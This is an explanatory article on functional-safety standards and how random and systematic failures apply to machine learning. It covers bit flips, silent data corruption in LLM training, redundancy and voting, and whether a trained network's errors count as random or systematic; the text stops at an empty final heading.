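# Random and systematic failures in machine learning: how learned errors are classified, and what that means for redundancy

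## What do safety engineers mean by a random failure and a systematic one?

Safety engineers classify failures by cause. A random hardware failure happens when a physical part wears out or is disturbed, for example by radiation striking a memory chip. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the design, manufacture or instructions, and it recurs under the same circumstances. Engineers manage random failures with statistics and spare parts, and systematic ones with careful work, review and testing. Machine learning components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, do not fit clearly into either category. The classification matters because extra copies of a component protect well against random failures but not against a mistake that every copy shares.

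### Functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly or failing in a safe way. Its parent standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on machine learning in safety functions, reproduces the standard's main definitions. The "equipment under control" may be a press, a boiler or a train. A safety function puts that equipment in a safe state, or keeps it there, when a specific hazardous event threatens. For example, a pressure switch that cuts off a boiler's burner performs a safety function. A thicker boiler wall also makes the boiler safer, but it is part of inherently safe design, which engineers are supposed to try before they add protective devices.

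Individual industries have their own standards, many of them adapted from IEC 61508. Carmakers use ISO 26262, and developers of aircraft software use DO-178C. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the first part of its successor, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026.

Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the engineer's task as reducing risk below a level that society tolerates in the given context. Nobody in the field aims for zero risk, and the tolerated level changes over time. The Wright brothers accepted dangers that no airline could ask its passengers to accept today.

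### Fault, error and failure

The terms fault, error and failure come largely from the French computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aerospace, rail and car industries, uses his definition of a fault. A fault is a defect. When something activates it, it produces an error, which is a wrong state inside the system. If the error reaches the output and the system stops doing what it is there to do, the system has failed.

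A cracked solder joint in a smoke alarm's sensing circuit is a fault. If smoke enters the alarm and the crack makes the circuit register clean air, that incorrect reading is an error. If the horn then stays silent, the alarm's silence is a failure. Without a fire, the joint could stay cracked for years and do no harm.

Now suppose that every joint is sound, but the programmer set the alarm's threshold too high for the thin smoke of a smouldering mattress. The defect again leads to a wrong reading and then a silent horn. But every alarm of that model has had this defect since it left the factory, so replacing the alarm with a new one of the same model doesn't fix the problem.

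### The two definitions

The cracked joint leads to what IEC 61508 calls a random hardware failure. *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* (Schäbe, 2025) gives the standard's definition as a failure that occurs "at a random point in time" and results from one or more mechanisms by which hardware degrades. Under ISO 26262, such a failure can occur unpredictably during the life of the hardware and follows a probability distribution.

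The badly chosen threshold leads to a systematic failure. IEC 61508 defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", where only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or something similar can remove the cause. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) quotes the ISO 26262 definition, which is nearly the same.

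Random failures are defined by their timing and physical mechanism, and systematic failures by their cause and remedy, so a systematic failure can still happen at an unpredictable time. Schäbe makes this point and separates two cases. In the first, the system contains a plain mistake, such as a software bug or a part that cannot stand a temperature it is specified for, and it fails as soon as external conditions trigger it. In the second, the mistake leaves a weak spot. For example, a designer makes a bracket too thin, and metal fatigue, an ordinary random mechanism, then breaks a part that would otherwise have lasted. "Deterministic" in the definition means that an investigator can name a definite cause, even if nobody could have predicted when the failure would happen.

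Another standard, ISO/TR 12489, distinguishes the two a little differently. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary, gives its definition. Under that definition, a systematic failure occurs with probability 1 once its conditions are met, whereas a random failure may or may not occur, at a rate that analysts may be able to predict. The definition also counts human slips from tiredness or inattention as random. IEC 61508's "random hardware failure" excludes such slips, so the boundary depends somewhat on which standard engineers use.

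### How engineers handle random failures

Many factors affect when a part fails, including its material, its load and how people use it. Nobody can track them all for one relay, but failures across thousands of relays are regular enough to describe statistically. Engineers summarise them as a failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour of operation. The rate usually follows a bathtub-shaped curve as parts age. It is high at first, while badly made parts fail, then low and flat, and then rises as the remaining parts wear out.

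Most analysts work only with the flat stretch. If the rate is a constant λ, the probability that a part has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). A part with a rate of one failure per million hours has a probability of about 0.009 of failing within a year. The constant rate is a simplification, and to keep it roughly true engineers have to run new parts before delivery so that the weak ones fail in the factory (burn-in), and replace old parts before ageing starts. Schäbe finds that the standards cover both practices unevenly. IEC 61508 requires burn-in only for its two most demanding grades, and several other standards do not treat ageing at all.

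Once engineers know the failure rates, they have two main tools, diagnostics and redundancy. Diagnostics catch a fault before it does damage. For instance, a self-test might run every few seconds and shut the machine down if a circuit returns the wrong result. Engineers measure how well diagnostics work by their diagnostic coverage, which Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, quoting the standard, defines as the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that the safety mechanisms detect or control. If a chip fails 100 times per billion hours and the coverage is 99 per cent, one failure per billion hours is neither detected nor controlled. Redundancy means having several channels for the same function, so that the function continues if one channel fails.

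### Safety integrity levels

How much of this a system needs depends on how much risk it has to remove. IEC 61508 sets the requirement as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. Each level has a target failure probability, whose form depends on how often the safety function is needed. For a function needed at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the target is the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand. For one that works more often or continuously, it is the probability of a dangerous failure per hour.

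| SIL | Dangerous failure on demand (function needed at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (function needed more often or continuously) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose that pressure in a boiler would rise to a dangerous level about once in ten years, and that the owner and the regulator will tolerate an explosion once in 50,000 years. The shutdown function has to cut the risk by a factor of 5,000, so it may fail on at most one demand in 5,000. That is a probability of 0.0002, which is in the range for SIL 3. For comparison, the National Academies suggest SIL 1 for the traffic lights at a junction and SIL 4 for the flight controls of a fly-by-wire aircraft, where electronics carry the pilot's commands.

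Engineers can calculate whether the hardware meets such a target because they have failure rates for its parts. They have no such figures for systematic failures, so the standard requires rigorous development instead. A device's rating for this rigour, also from 1 to 4, is called its systematic capability. IEC's draft third edition of the software part describes the measures for avoiding and controlling software faults as "graded against the required systematic capability". For example, at a modest level it may be enough for tests to take every branch of the program at least once. At the highest levels, assessors expect tests to show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself, which takes far more work. The requirements for specification, design method, independent review and quality management also become stricter at higher levels.

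A safety function must meet the requirements for both random and systematic failures. In general, its safety integrity level (SIL) can be no higher than the lowest systematic capability among its devices, even if its random hardware failure figures would allow a higher level.

So software is called fit for SIL 3 because of how people made it, not because anyone has observed it failing on fewer than one demand in a thousand. According to Schäbe, groups of experts compiled the lists of measures from experience, aiming to make systematic failures rare enough to neglect beside the random ones. The lists may well achieve that, but what failure probability a given amount of reviewing and testing leads to is a matter of judgement.

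### Why software has no failure rate

When safety functions ran on hardware alone, engineers worried mostly about random failures. According to ISO/IEC, the focus moved towards systematic failures once software took over more of these functions. Delseny and colleagues note that ISO 26262 classifies all software failures as systematic, and IEC 61508 does the same.

A program does not wear out. It follows the same instructions on its ten-thousandth run as on its first, and has no degradation mechanism that could fit the definition of a random failure. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) draws the usual conclusion: because every software fault is systematic, analysts cannot deduce the reliability of a system that contains software by a method restricted to random failures, and have to use qualitative methods instead.

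Some systematic failures look random. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments* gives the example of a race condition, in which two parts of a program use the same stored value at the same time and one interferes with the other's work. The failure may occur only once in a million runs, depending on small differences in timing. But its cause is a design mistake, and correcting that mistake removes the failure permanently. Counting how often the failure occurs would do little to help find the mistake.

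According to *Random versus Systematic Failures*, an article from the safety consultancy exida, the standards committee also reasoned that systematic failures did not belong in a failure rate because a change of design or procedure could fix them permanently. The committee assumed that the fix would always be completely effective. That is a generous assumption, since a software update sometimes needs a second update to repair it.

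Other standards base the distinction on whether the probability of failure can be measured. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) collects the relevant passages. The US military standard MIL-STD-882E calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine and says it cannot be based on historical data. DO-178C states that engineers cannot quantify the likelihood of a software error as they do for random hardware failures.

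*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) argues that software failures can still follow a statistical pattern. A program's faults stay fixed, but its inputs arrive more or less at random, so the times at which they trigger a fault are random too. If faults are rarely triggered, and different faults cause failures independently of one another, then by a theorem of Grigelionis the failures taken together behave approximately like a Poisson process, the same model that engineers use for hardware with a constant failure rate.

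The argument is sound within its limits, and it shows that the absence of a failure rate in the standards is a convention about what to count. The convention is attractive because the rate the argument yields describes a program together with its surroundings. The smoke alarm with the badly set threshold misses smouldering fires, so its failure rate depends on what share of a building's fires smoulder, and it changes when the owner moves house. Hardware failure rates also vary with conditions, but engineers have long experience of correcting for heat and load.

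### Three channels and a vote

A small calculation shows why the distinction matters in practice. Suppose that a computer room has a smoke detector that fails to report a fire with probability p = 0.001. The owner installs three such detectors and connects them to a voter, a device that triggers the extinguishers when at least two of the three report smoke. Engineers call this two-out-of-three voting. It also prevents a single false alarm from setting off the extinguishers.

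Assume that the voter itself never fails. The system then misses a fire only if at least two detectors miss it. If the detectors fail independently, the probability that exactly two fail is 3p²(1 − p), since there are three ways to choose the one that still works. The probability that all three fail is p³. Together:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 0.000003

Three detectors together are more than 300 times as reliable as one. A single detector's figure falls in the table's SIL 2 range, just short of SIL 3, while the figure for all three is better than SIL 4 requires.

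This result depends on the detectors failing independently. That assumption is reasonable for cracked joints and worn sensors, at least if the detectors do not share a power supply or hang in the same damp corner. Now suppose the probability of 0.001 comes from a bug. All three detectors run the same program, and one fire in a thousand produces a kind of smoke that the program fails to detect. When that smoke reaches all three detectors, they all miss it, so the voter receives three matching reports of clean air and does nothing. The system fails with probability 0.001, the same as a single detector.

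ISO 26262 calls these dependent failures, meaning that the probability of their happening together is not the product of their separate probabilities. IEC 61508 ties the SIL to systematic capability because otherwise a manufacturer could add copies of a poorly written program until the calculated failure probability met the SIL 4 target. Three teams could each write a different program instead, but separately written programs fail on the same inputs more often than independence would predict.

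### What a trained classifier is

A classifier is a program that assigns its input to one of several categories. One in a car might take a camera image and return "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "empty road". Nobody could write rules that recognise a pedestrian in every coat and every light, so developers let the program learn from examples. They collect many images, and people attach the correct category, called the label, to each. The classifier is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a procedure compares the function's outputs with the labels, computes a score for how wrong they are (the loss), and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, repeating these steps many times. In the simplest arrangement, which Delseny and colleagues consider for certified systems, learning ends before the product enters service. The developers freeze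 the parameters and install the same set in every car.

A frozen classifier resembles ordinary software in the respects that matter for the standards. It does not wear out, and every copy normally gives the same answer to the same image. But when it mistakes a pedestrian for empty road, an engineer may find no faulty instruction, because the code that runs the network can be correct. The error then comes from the parameters, which were learned from the training data.

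Delseny and colleagues list three reasons a learned function can differ from the ideal one. The developers may have chosen a family of functions that doesn't include the ideal one, the training examples are only a sample of the world, and the training procedure may not find the best parameters that the examples allow. Machine learning researchers call each of the resulting gaps an "error", in a sense unrelated to Laprie's. Some gap usually remains even after competent work. Delseny and colleagues also describe learning algorithms as fundamentally stochastic, unlike conventional programs. Safety engineers disagree about whether a classifier's wrong answer is a systematic failure, like a bug, or something closer to a random one.

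## What do random hardware faults do to a neural network?

Some failures in the chips that run a trained network fit the standards' definition of a random hardware failure exactly. For example, a stray particle or a worn transistor can change a number during a calculation. Most of these changes don't affect the network's answer, but a few make it badly wrong, depending largely on which bit of the number changes.

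### Transient, intermittent and permanent faults

Engineers classify hardware faults by how long they last. A transient fault happens once. For example, a high-energy particle can change a 0 stored in a memory cell to a 1, but the cell works normally again once the computer writes a new value to it.

A permanent fault stays in the chip. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) trace permanent faults to manufacturing defects that slipped through testing, weak structures that fail early in a chip's life, and wear. The simplest kind is a stuck-at fault, in which one point in a circuit always carries a 0, or always a 1, whatever the input. An intermittent fault comes and goes. For example, a degraded transistor may switch slightly too slowly, so that the circuit delivers a wrong value only at certain voltages or clock frequencies.

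These faults can corrupt a network's weights, which are most of its learned parameters, or its activations, the intermediate results that each layer passes to the next. Weights stay in memory, so a corrupted weight affects every calculation that uses it until someone reloads the model. A corrupted activation affects only the calculation in progress.

A neural network's arithmetic usually runs on a graphics processor (GPU), and the pattern of errors depends on which part fails. Tyagi and colleagues simulated stuck-at faults in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100. A fault in a tensor core, the unit that multiplies matrices, corrupted small patches of the result, always in the same bit. A fault in an ordinary arithmetic unit left most results correct but produced an occasional extreme outlier. A fault in a cache line corrupted a whole row of a matrix.

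Many memories carry an error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the hardware repair one wrong bit in a stored word and detect two. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that the code can miss three or more wrong bits and does not protect against mistakes in the arithmetic itself.

### One bit in one weight

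Take a weight of 0.5. In the common 32-bit format, a computer stores it in a binary version of scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction:

value = ± 1.fraction × 2^(exponent code − 127)

Since 0.5 is 1.0 × 2⁻¹, its exponent code is 126, or 01111110 in binary, and its fraction bits are all 0. Flipping a single bit then has these effects:

| Bit flipped | 0.5 becomes |
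|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that changing exponent bit j, counting from 0, from 0 to 1 multiplies a number by 2^(2^j), and changing it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor. For the highest of eight exponent bits, the factor is 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Every number between −2 and 2 has a 0 in that position, so flipping the bit enormously increases the magnitude of nearly any weight in a typical network.

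*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces one bit flip through a language model. The flip changed a value of about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷. A later instruction multiplied another number by this value, and the error spread from there to the output.

The effect of a bit flip also depends on the number format. The 16-bit format float16 has only five exponent bits, so flipping the highest one turns 0.5 into 32,768. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, has eight exponent bits, like the 32-bit format, so a flip can change a value by as much as it can in 32 bits. Huang, Di and Li (2026) found in *Not All Errors Are Equal* that models recovered from flips best when they stored numbers as integers, followed by float16, the 32-bit format and bfloat16.

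### Why most flips do no harm

Each layer adds up thousands of products, so a change in the seventh decimal place barely affects the sum, and a weight that shrinks to almost zero removes only one small contribution. Normalisation steps, which rescale the activations to a standard size, dampen larger errors. A classifier then picks the category with the highest score, so an error that leaves the ranking unchanged has no effect on the answer.

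An error late in the network has fewer layers left to dampen it. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy fell most when they flipped bits in the last three or four layers. Chai and colleagues found that the final output stage was the most vulnerable component and normalisation was the least vulnerable.

Both teams used fault injection, in which researchers cause faults on purpose and observe the results. Chai and colleagues flipped bits inside GPU instructions while six language models, with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters, were answering test questions. A single random flip led to a crash or a changed output in 21.7 per cent of runs on average, and eight flips did so in 85.6 per cent. Many of the crashes came from corrupted memory addresses. A crash is often easier to handle than a silent error, where the output changes without a crash, because the system can detect the crash and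 go to a safe state. The frequency of silent errors depended heavily on which bit was flipped. Flipping the highest exponent bit caused them in 23.4 per cent of runs on GPT2 and 24.2 per cent on Llama 3.2, whereas flipping low-order bits did so in less than 1 per cent.

Huang and colleagues tested three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters on 13 sets of questions, flipping one bit at a random place in a weight or an activation. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5 on mathematics and coding tasks.

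Those averages combine very uneven effects. On one set of yes-or-no questions, random bit flips in the activations while Microsoft's Phi model was reading the question lowered its accuracy from 84.0 to 82.7 per cent. When the flip always hit the highest exponent bit, accuracy fell to 62.8 per cent, but it stayed above 80 for every other position. A float16 number has 16 bits, so if flips in one position lower accuracy by 21 points and flips in the others have no effect, the average loss is 1.3 points, the same as the measured loss.

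Some faults never become errors in Laprie's sense. For example, a mixture-of-experts model sends each input through only some of its subnetworks, called "experts". In tests by Huang and colleagues, 20 to 30 per cent of the experts were active, and a corrupted weight in an inactive expert had no effect.

### Silent data corruption in large training runs

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware computes a wrong result without signalling an error. It is rare on a single machine, but training a large language model can occupy more than ten thousand GPUs for months. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites early figures from Meta, which attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training to silent corruption, and Google, which estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

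More recently, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported 18 confirmed incidents on 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training at ByteDance. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours or so, or about one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, which is close to Google's estimate.

Lei and colleagues traced all 18 incidents to permanent defects in particular devices, but none of the defects caused errors every time. They replayed one matrix multiplication 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. A number that should have been −8.58 × 10²⁰ occasionally came out near zero, with the wrong sign, or as infinity. When they rescaled the input matrices, the errors appeared only within certain ranges of values. So whether a hardware defect causes an error can depend on the input, much as it does with a software bug. Unlike a software bug, the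 defect is confined to one chip, and the same program runs correctly on other chips.

This behaviour makes faulty GPUs hard to find in advance. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 of them, also at ByteDance, and reports that standard stress tests miss more than 60 per cent of defective devices. Burn-in before deployment caught only a quarter of the cases. About 40 per cent surfaced around a year after deployment. The manufacturer linked these to gradual changes in electrical resistance under heavy use. The sample is small, but the failure rate does not look constant, as it would be in the flat part of the bathtub curve.

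### How a passing fault becomes a lasting defect

In the forward pass of each training step, the network computes its outputs and the loss. In the backward pass, the computer calculates the gradients, which describe how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. The training procedure then uses the gradients to adjust the parameters. A wrong activation disappears after the step, but a wrong gradient changes the parameters that the next step starts from.

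Ma and colleagues trained identical models on healthy machines and on 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent corruption. When they trained from scratch, the loss curves looked almost identical, but the parameters drifted steadily apart. They also fine-tuned an existing model, training it further for a particular task. Most of the resulting models did about as well as the one fine-tuned on healthy hardware, and gave different answers from it on no more questions than a model that had seen the same data in a different order.

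The one exception was a faulty machine that produced a model with zero accuracy on a reading-comprehension task, compared with 90.8 per cent for the healthy machine's model. The failed model's loss had jumped near the end of training, too late for the remaining steps to repair the damage. Similar jumps on two other machines came earlier, and those models recovered.

Injection experiments show larger effects, partly because researchers choose harsh conditions. Altenbernd and colleagues trained models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters and injected faults about once every 100 steps, each lasting one to five steps. They targeted the parts of the backward pass where earlier tests had shown the worst effects, and they describe their fault rates as stress tests. The smallest model's final loss rose from 3.50 to 3.61, and each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps on average.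 When the computer repeated any step in which a detector flagged suspicious parameter changes, the final loss returned to 3.50. The repeated steps ran without injected faults, whereas a permanently defective chip might produce the fault again.

Xia and colleagues injected faults into different parts of two small language models during training. Their attention mechanism uses numbers called queries and keys to decide which earlier words matter for the next one. Faults in these numbers barely moved the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end. Faults in several other parts made the loss jump sharply, but later training steps mostly corrected the damage. An engineer who watches only the loss would therefore miss some harmful faults, while noticing many that are harmless.

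The same team used the exponent rule to protect the backward pass. Gradients are usually tiny numbers with many 0s in their exponents, so a flip there tends to enlarge them. The team multiplied the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass, which raised the exponents into a range where flips more often shrink the number, then divided the gradients by 2¹⁵ to restore the intended update. Together with checks on the forward pass, this kept training close to normal in two models of about a billion parameters or fewer and added 1.7 to 6.8 per cent to the running time.

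It is less clear how well larger models cope with recurring faults. Tyagi and colleagues argue that billions of later updates, usually assumed to dilute an isolated error, do not necessarily dilute the repeated errors of a defective chip. In their 7,664 training runs, models tolerated infrequent faults, but training collapsed even at moderate fault rates for some circuits and number formats.

The classification of a failure depends on where the damage ends up. During training, engineers regularly save the parameters in a file called a checkpoint. If they save one after an undetected corruption and later deploy it, every copy of the product contains the altered parameters. Replacing the faulty GPU no longer helps, and the developers have to return to an earlier checkpoint or retrain. Although the GPU failure was random in the strict sense of IEC 61508, the defect it left in the product behaves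 like a systematic one.

### Comparing copies

Once a model is in service, a hardware fault usually affects one copy, and engineers can find it by comparing that copy with another. Zheng and colleagues describe ten training runs that ByteDance's engineers started from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss jumped in six of them, at different steps. A bug in the code would normally have caused the jump at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware and found a defective GPU. The team then built a diagnostic system that divides a cluster into two replicas, gives both the same data and compares fingerprints of their intermediate results. This works because healthy machines produce identical bits once engineers have removed other sources of numerical variation, as Ma and colleagues confirmed on all 15 of their healthy machines.

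Comparing two copies or two runs of a model can also reveal faults while it is in use. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, 2025) locates corrupted parameters by comparing a damaged model's internal activations with those of a clean copy. Huang and colleagues had a model generate the first word of its answer twice and start again if the two versions differed. The check caught 82 per cent of the faults that would have lowered accuracy and increased the time to the first word by 3.4 per cent. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the stored record of the question, which both attempts read, so both gave the same wrong word. With three copies that share no faulty part, a majority vote can also correct the error.

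Voting among three computers does not help when all three run the same classifier and it mistakes a pedestrian for empty road. If none of the computers has a hardware fault, their outputs are identical, so the voter passes "empty road" to the braking system.

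## Is a neural network's wrong answer a random or a systematic failure?

A neural network's wrong answer is usually a systematic failure under the definitions in the standards. Once training ends, the network gives the same wrong answer whenever it receives exactly the same input, and only a change to its design or training removes the mistake. Some safety engineers still count learned errors as random because training is a statistical process. Others consider the cause systematic but argue that the inputs that trigger it arrive at random, so failures in use have a probability. This third position is the strongest, but it also applies to ordinary software, so it doesn't show what is special about learning.

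### A fixed function

The argument for "systematic" runs as follows:

1. Once training ends, the network is a fixed function, so identical inputs produce identical outputs.
2. An input that produces a wrong output once will therefore produce it every time.
3. Repairing or replacing the computer doesn't help. Someone has to change the parameters, the training data or the system around the network.
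4. IEC 61508 calls a failure systematic when it has a definite cause that only a change of this kind can remove.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, makes the determinism argument for aircraft systems. If a trained model no longer changes, its responses are "systematic in being correct or incorrect". Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*, more cautiously reach a similar conclusion for medical devices. IEC 61508 treats software faults as systematic, which would make every fault of a learned system systematic too, but the standard does not explicitly discuss learned systems. Petersen and colleagues compare biased datasets and fragile models to software bugs, since all come from an imperfect design process. One of their examples is a system that diagnosed hip fractures mainly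 from patients' traits and hospital records, almost regardless of the X-ray, a mistake the same model would repeat on a new computer.

The case for calling a wrong answer a systematic failure is weakest on the "definite cause". Investigators could name one in the hip-fracture system, but for a single misread image, the only cause anyone can name may be the whole combination of training data, architecture and parameters. A defender can reply that the definition requires only a removable cause, however large. But removing the cause is also less certain than fixing a bug. Retraining may correct the misread image and cause the network to misread another, because both answers depend on the same parameters.

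### What a failure rate leaves out

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf raises a practical objection to some AI researchers' use of failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list a system's parts, the ways each can fail and the consequences. The method works well for hardware because engineers know what each part should do and how often it breaks, but it concentrates on single parts and can miss failures that emerge only when parts work together. Khlaaf also argues that measuring software safety through random failures is "technically infeasible" and does little to uncover the design problems behind systematic ones.

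*An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a 2017 paper, takes the more relaxed view that the failure analysis ISO 26262 already recommends also applies to learned components. According to the paper, learned components do have faults of their own, in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set. But all of these faults cause an incorrect output for some input, and most failures of ordinary software take that form too.

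The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Engineers can enter "misses a pedestrian" in a table of failure modes and work out what the car will then do. But they can't learn from the table that the training set contained hardly any pedestrians in the rain, so they also have to examine the data and the training. Khlaaf recommends assessing risks for the system as a whole, under operating conditions that its developers have defined.

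Khlaaf's argument allows a systematic failure to be given a probability. In one example, a language model's text encodes bias that harms some groups more than others, and Khlaaf rates the likelihood as "occasional", between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Khlaaf also calls the behaviour of machine learning models "non-deterministic", which is not strictly true of a frozen classifier. The argument doesn't depend on this, because a network can be perfectly repeatable and still too complex for anyone to predict.

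### Learning as a source of randomness

Delseny and colleagues instead argue that random errors affect machine learning, because all machine learning is stochastic. They take their definitions from the theory of measurement, where a random error makes repeated measurements of the same thing differ and a systematic error shifts them all in the same way. Since ISO 26262 considers only systematic errors in software, they conclude that the current software standards do not apply to learned software and that engineers need new ones covering both kinds of error.

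ISO 26262 defines random hardware *failures*, but the white paper replaces "failure" with "error" to keep its terminology consistent, according to a footnote. The argument goes wrong here because "error" then covers both a broken part and scatter in repeated measurements. A frozen network gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, so by the measurement definition its error on that image is systematic.

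The scatter that Delseny and colleagues have in mind appears between networks. They refer to the trade-off between bias and variance, two components of a learned model's expected error. Bias comes from wrong assumptions in the learning method, and variance from its sensitivity to small changes in the training data. Suppose that developers train five networks on different samples of data, and each estimates the distance to a pedestrian who is really 22 metres away. The estimates are 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 metres. Their average is 20, so the bias is −2 metres, and they scatter around that average with a variance of 2. The average squared error is then:

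bias² + variance = 4 + 2 = 6

If the manufacturer installs the network that answered 18, the car's estimate for that image will be four metres short every time. The variance describes the networks the developers might have produced and gives little information about how one of them behaves after installation.

Kaiser, Griessl and colleagues (2022) give a shorter version of the argument in *VEDLIoT*, a report on a European project for deep learning in connected devices. They write that engineers can no longer assume that software has only systematic faults, because deep learning is probabilistic. Their reasons are that nobody can guarantee absolutely that a network will perform as intended, and that its behaviour depends on the training and validation data. Both statements are true, but the lack of a guarantee does not make a failure random, since large conventional programs rarely have one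 either. The project's monitoring method, which checks a network's outputs against those of a copy, can expose a hardware fault or an attack but not a learned mistake.

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) gives the most developed argument that a network's wrong answers are random failures. Braband and Schäbe argue that because a network learns from a sample, its learned parameters are random values with some spread, and the decisions based on them are random too. A learned component therefore has a failure probability, which they say engineers should count toward the limit on dangerous random failures. For instance, a SIL 2 shutdown function may fail on at most 1 demand in 100, a probability of 0.01. If its hardware contributes 0.004, the classifier may contribute at most 0.006.

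Their example is a program that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured number. In each group the number follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the program answers "right" whenever the number exceeds a threshold z. The probability that it misclassifies a "left" object is:

α = 1 − Φ((z − m) / σ)

Here m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the "left" group, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If m is 0, σ is 1 and z is 3, the program misclassifies about 1 in 740 "left" objects.

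The rule is deterministic, so it misclassifies a "left" object that measures 3.2 every time. Chance affects which object comes next. It also affects the choice of threshold, because the program estimates m and σ from examples, and different examples would lead to a different threshold. Once the developers have fixed the threshold, it no longer varies.

The budget proposal still holds despite this objection. The standards leave software failures out of the calculation on the assumption that careful development makes them rare enough to neglect. If a well-made classifier still gets 1 input in 740 wrong, that assumption fails, and the calculation has to include those errors whether they are classed as random or systematic.

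### Systematic cause, random arrival

Software reliability researchers had a way to count such errors without calling their cause random long before deep learning. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, argue that "systematic" describes how a fault turns into a failure, not when failures occur. The timing depends on which inputs happen to arrive, as *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* also points out. Developers can't predict the failures because they don't know which inputs trigger a fault. If they did, they could fix it. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that probability is as appropriate for software as for hardware.

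Almost the same reasoning applies to a frozen network. Pai calls the network's answers systematic but also defines a failure probability for it by weighting each wrongly answered input by how often that input occurs. These claims are consistent because the network determines which inputs it answers wrongly, and its surroundings determine how often those inputs occur.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject the assumption in many reliability models that runs of a program are a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with the same probability of failure each time. They argue that software often breaks this assumption. A program with a 16-bit counter may work 65,535 times and fail on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. A program that mishandles 29 February could have run from 1 March 2016 for 35,040 hours without a failure,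 and then failed on 29 February 2020.

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples violate the conditions of the model. Anyone using the model has to define a trial and then show that earlier trials do not affect later ones. Resetting the memory before every run prevents the counter from affecting later runs. The date is one of the program's inputs, so a test that never included a leap day does not show how the program behaves on leap days. Ladkin compares this to a company that tests its coins for fairness indoors in summer and sells them to people who toss them in a windy beer garden.

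Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, also call the leap-year case a textbook mistake in sampling. They accept that the simple model is sometimes wrong and point to more general models for those cases. The simple model suits the protection system of a nuclear reactor, where a year may pass between demands. The requirement for the software-based primary protection system at Britain's Sizewell B power station was at most 1 failure per 1,000 demands, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. Both sides agree that testing before service cannot demonstrate the extreme reliability that aviation requires.

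Ladkin's conditions matter for networks too. An image classifier that keeps no memory between images avoids the problem of the counter. But a car's camera takes many pictures of one pedestrian, and a network that misses the pedestrian in one frame will probably miss them in the next, nearly identical one. The natural trial is therefore the whole encounter, and engineers who count every frame as an independent trial will badly underestimate how often the car misses the pedestrian altogether. A network tested only in summer has the same problem as the program that had never run on a leap day, because its tests left out conditions it will meet in use.

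### What learning changes

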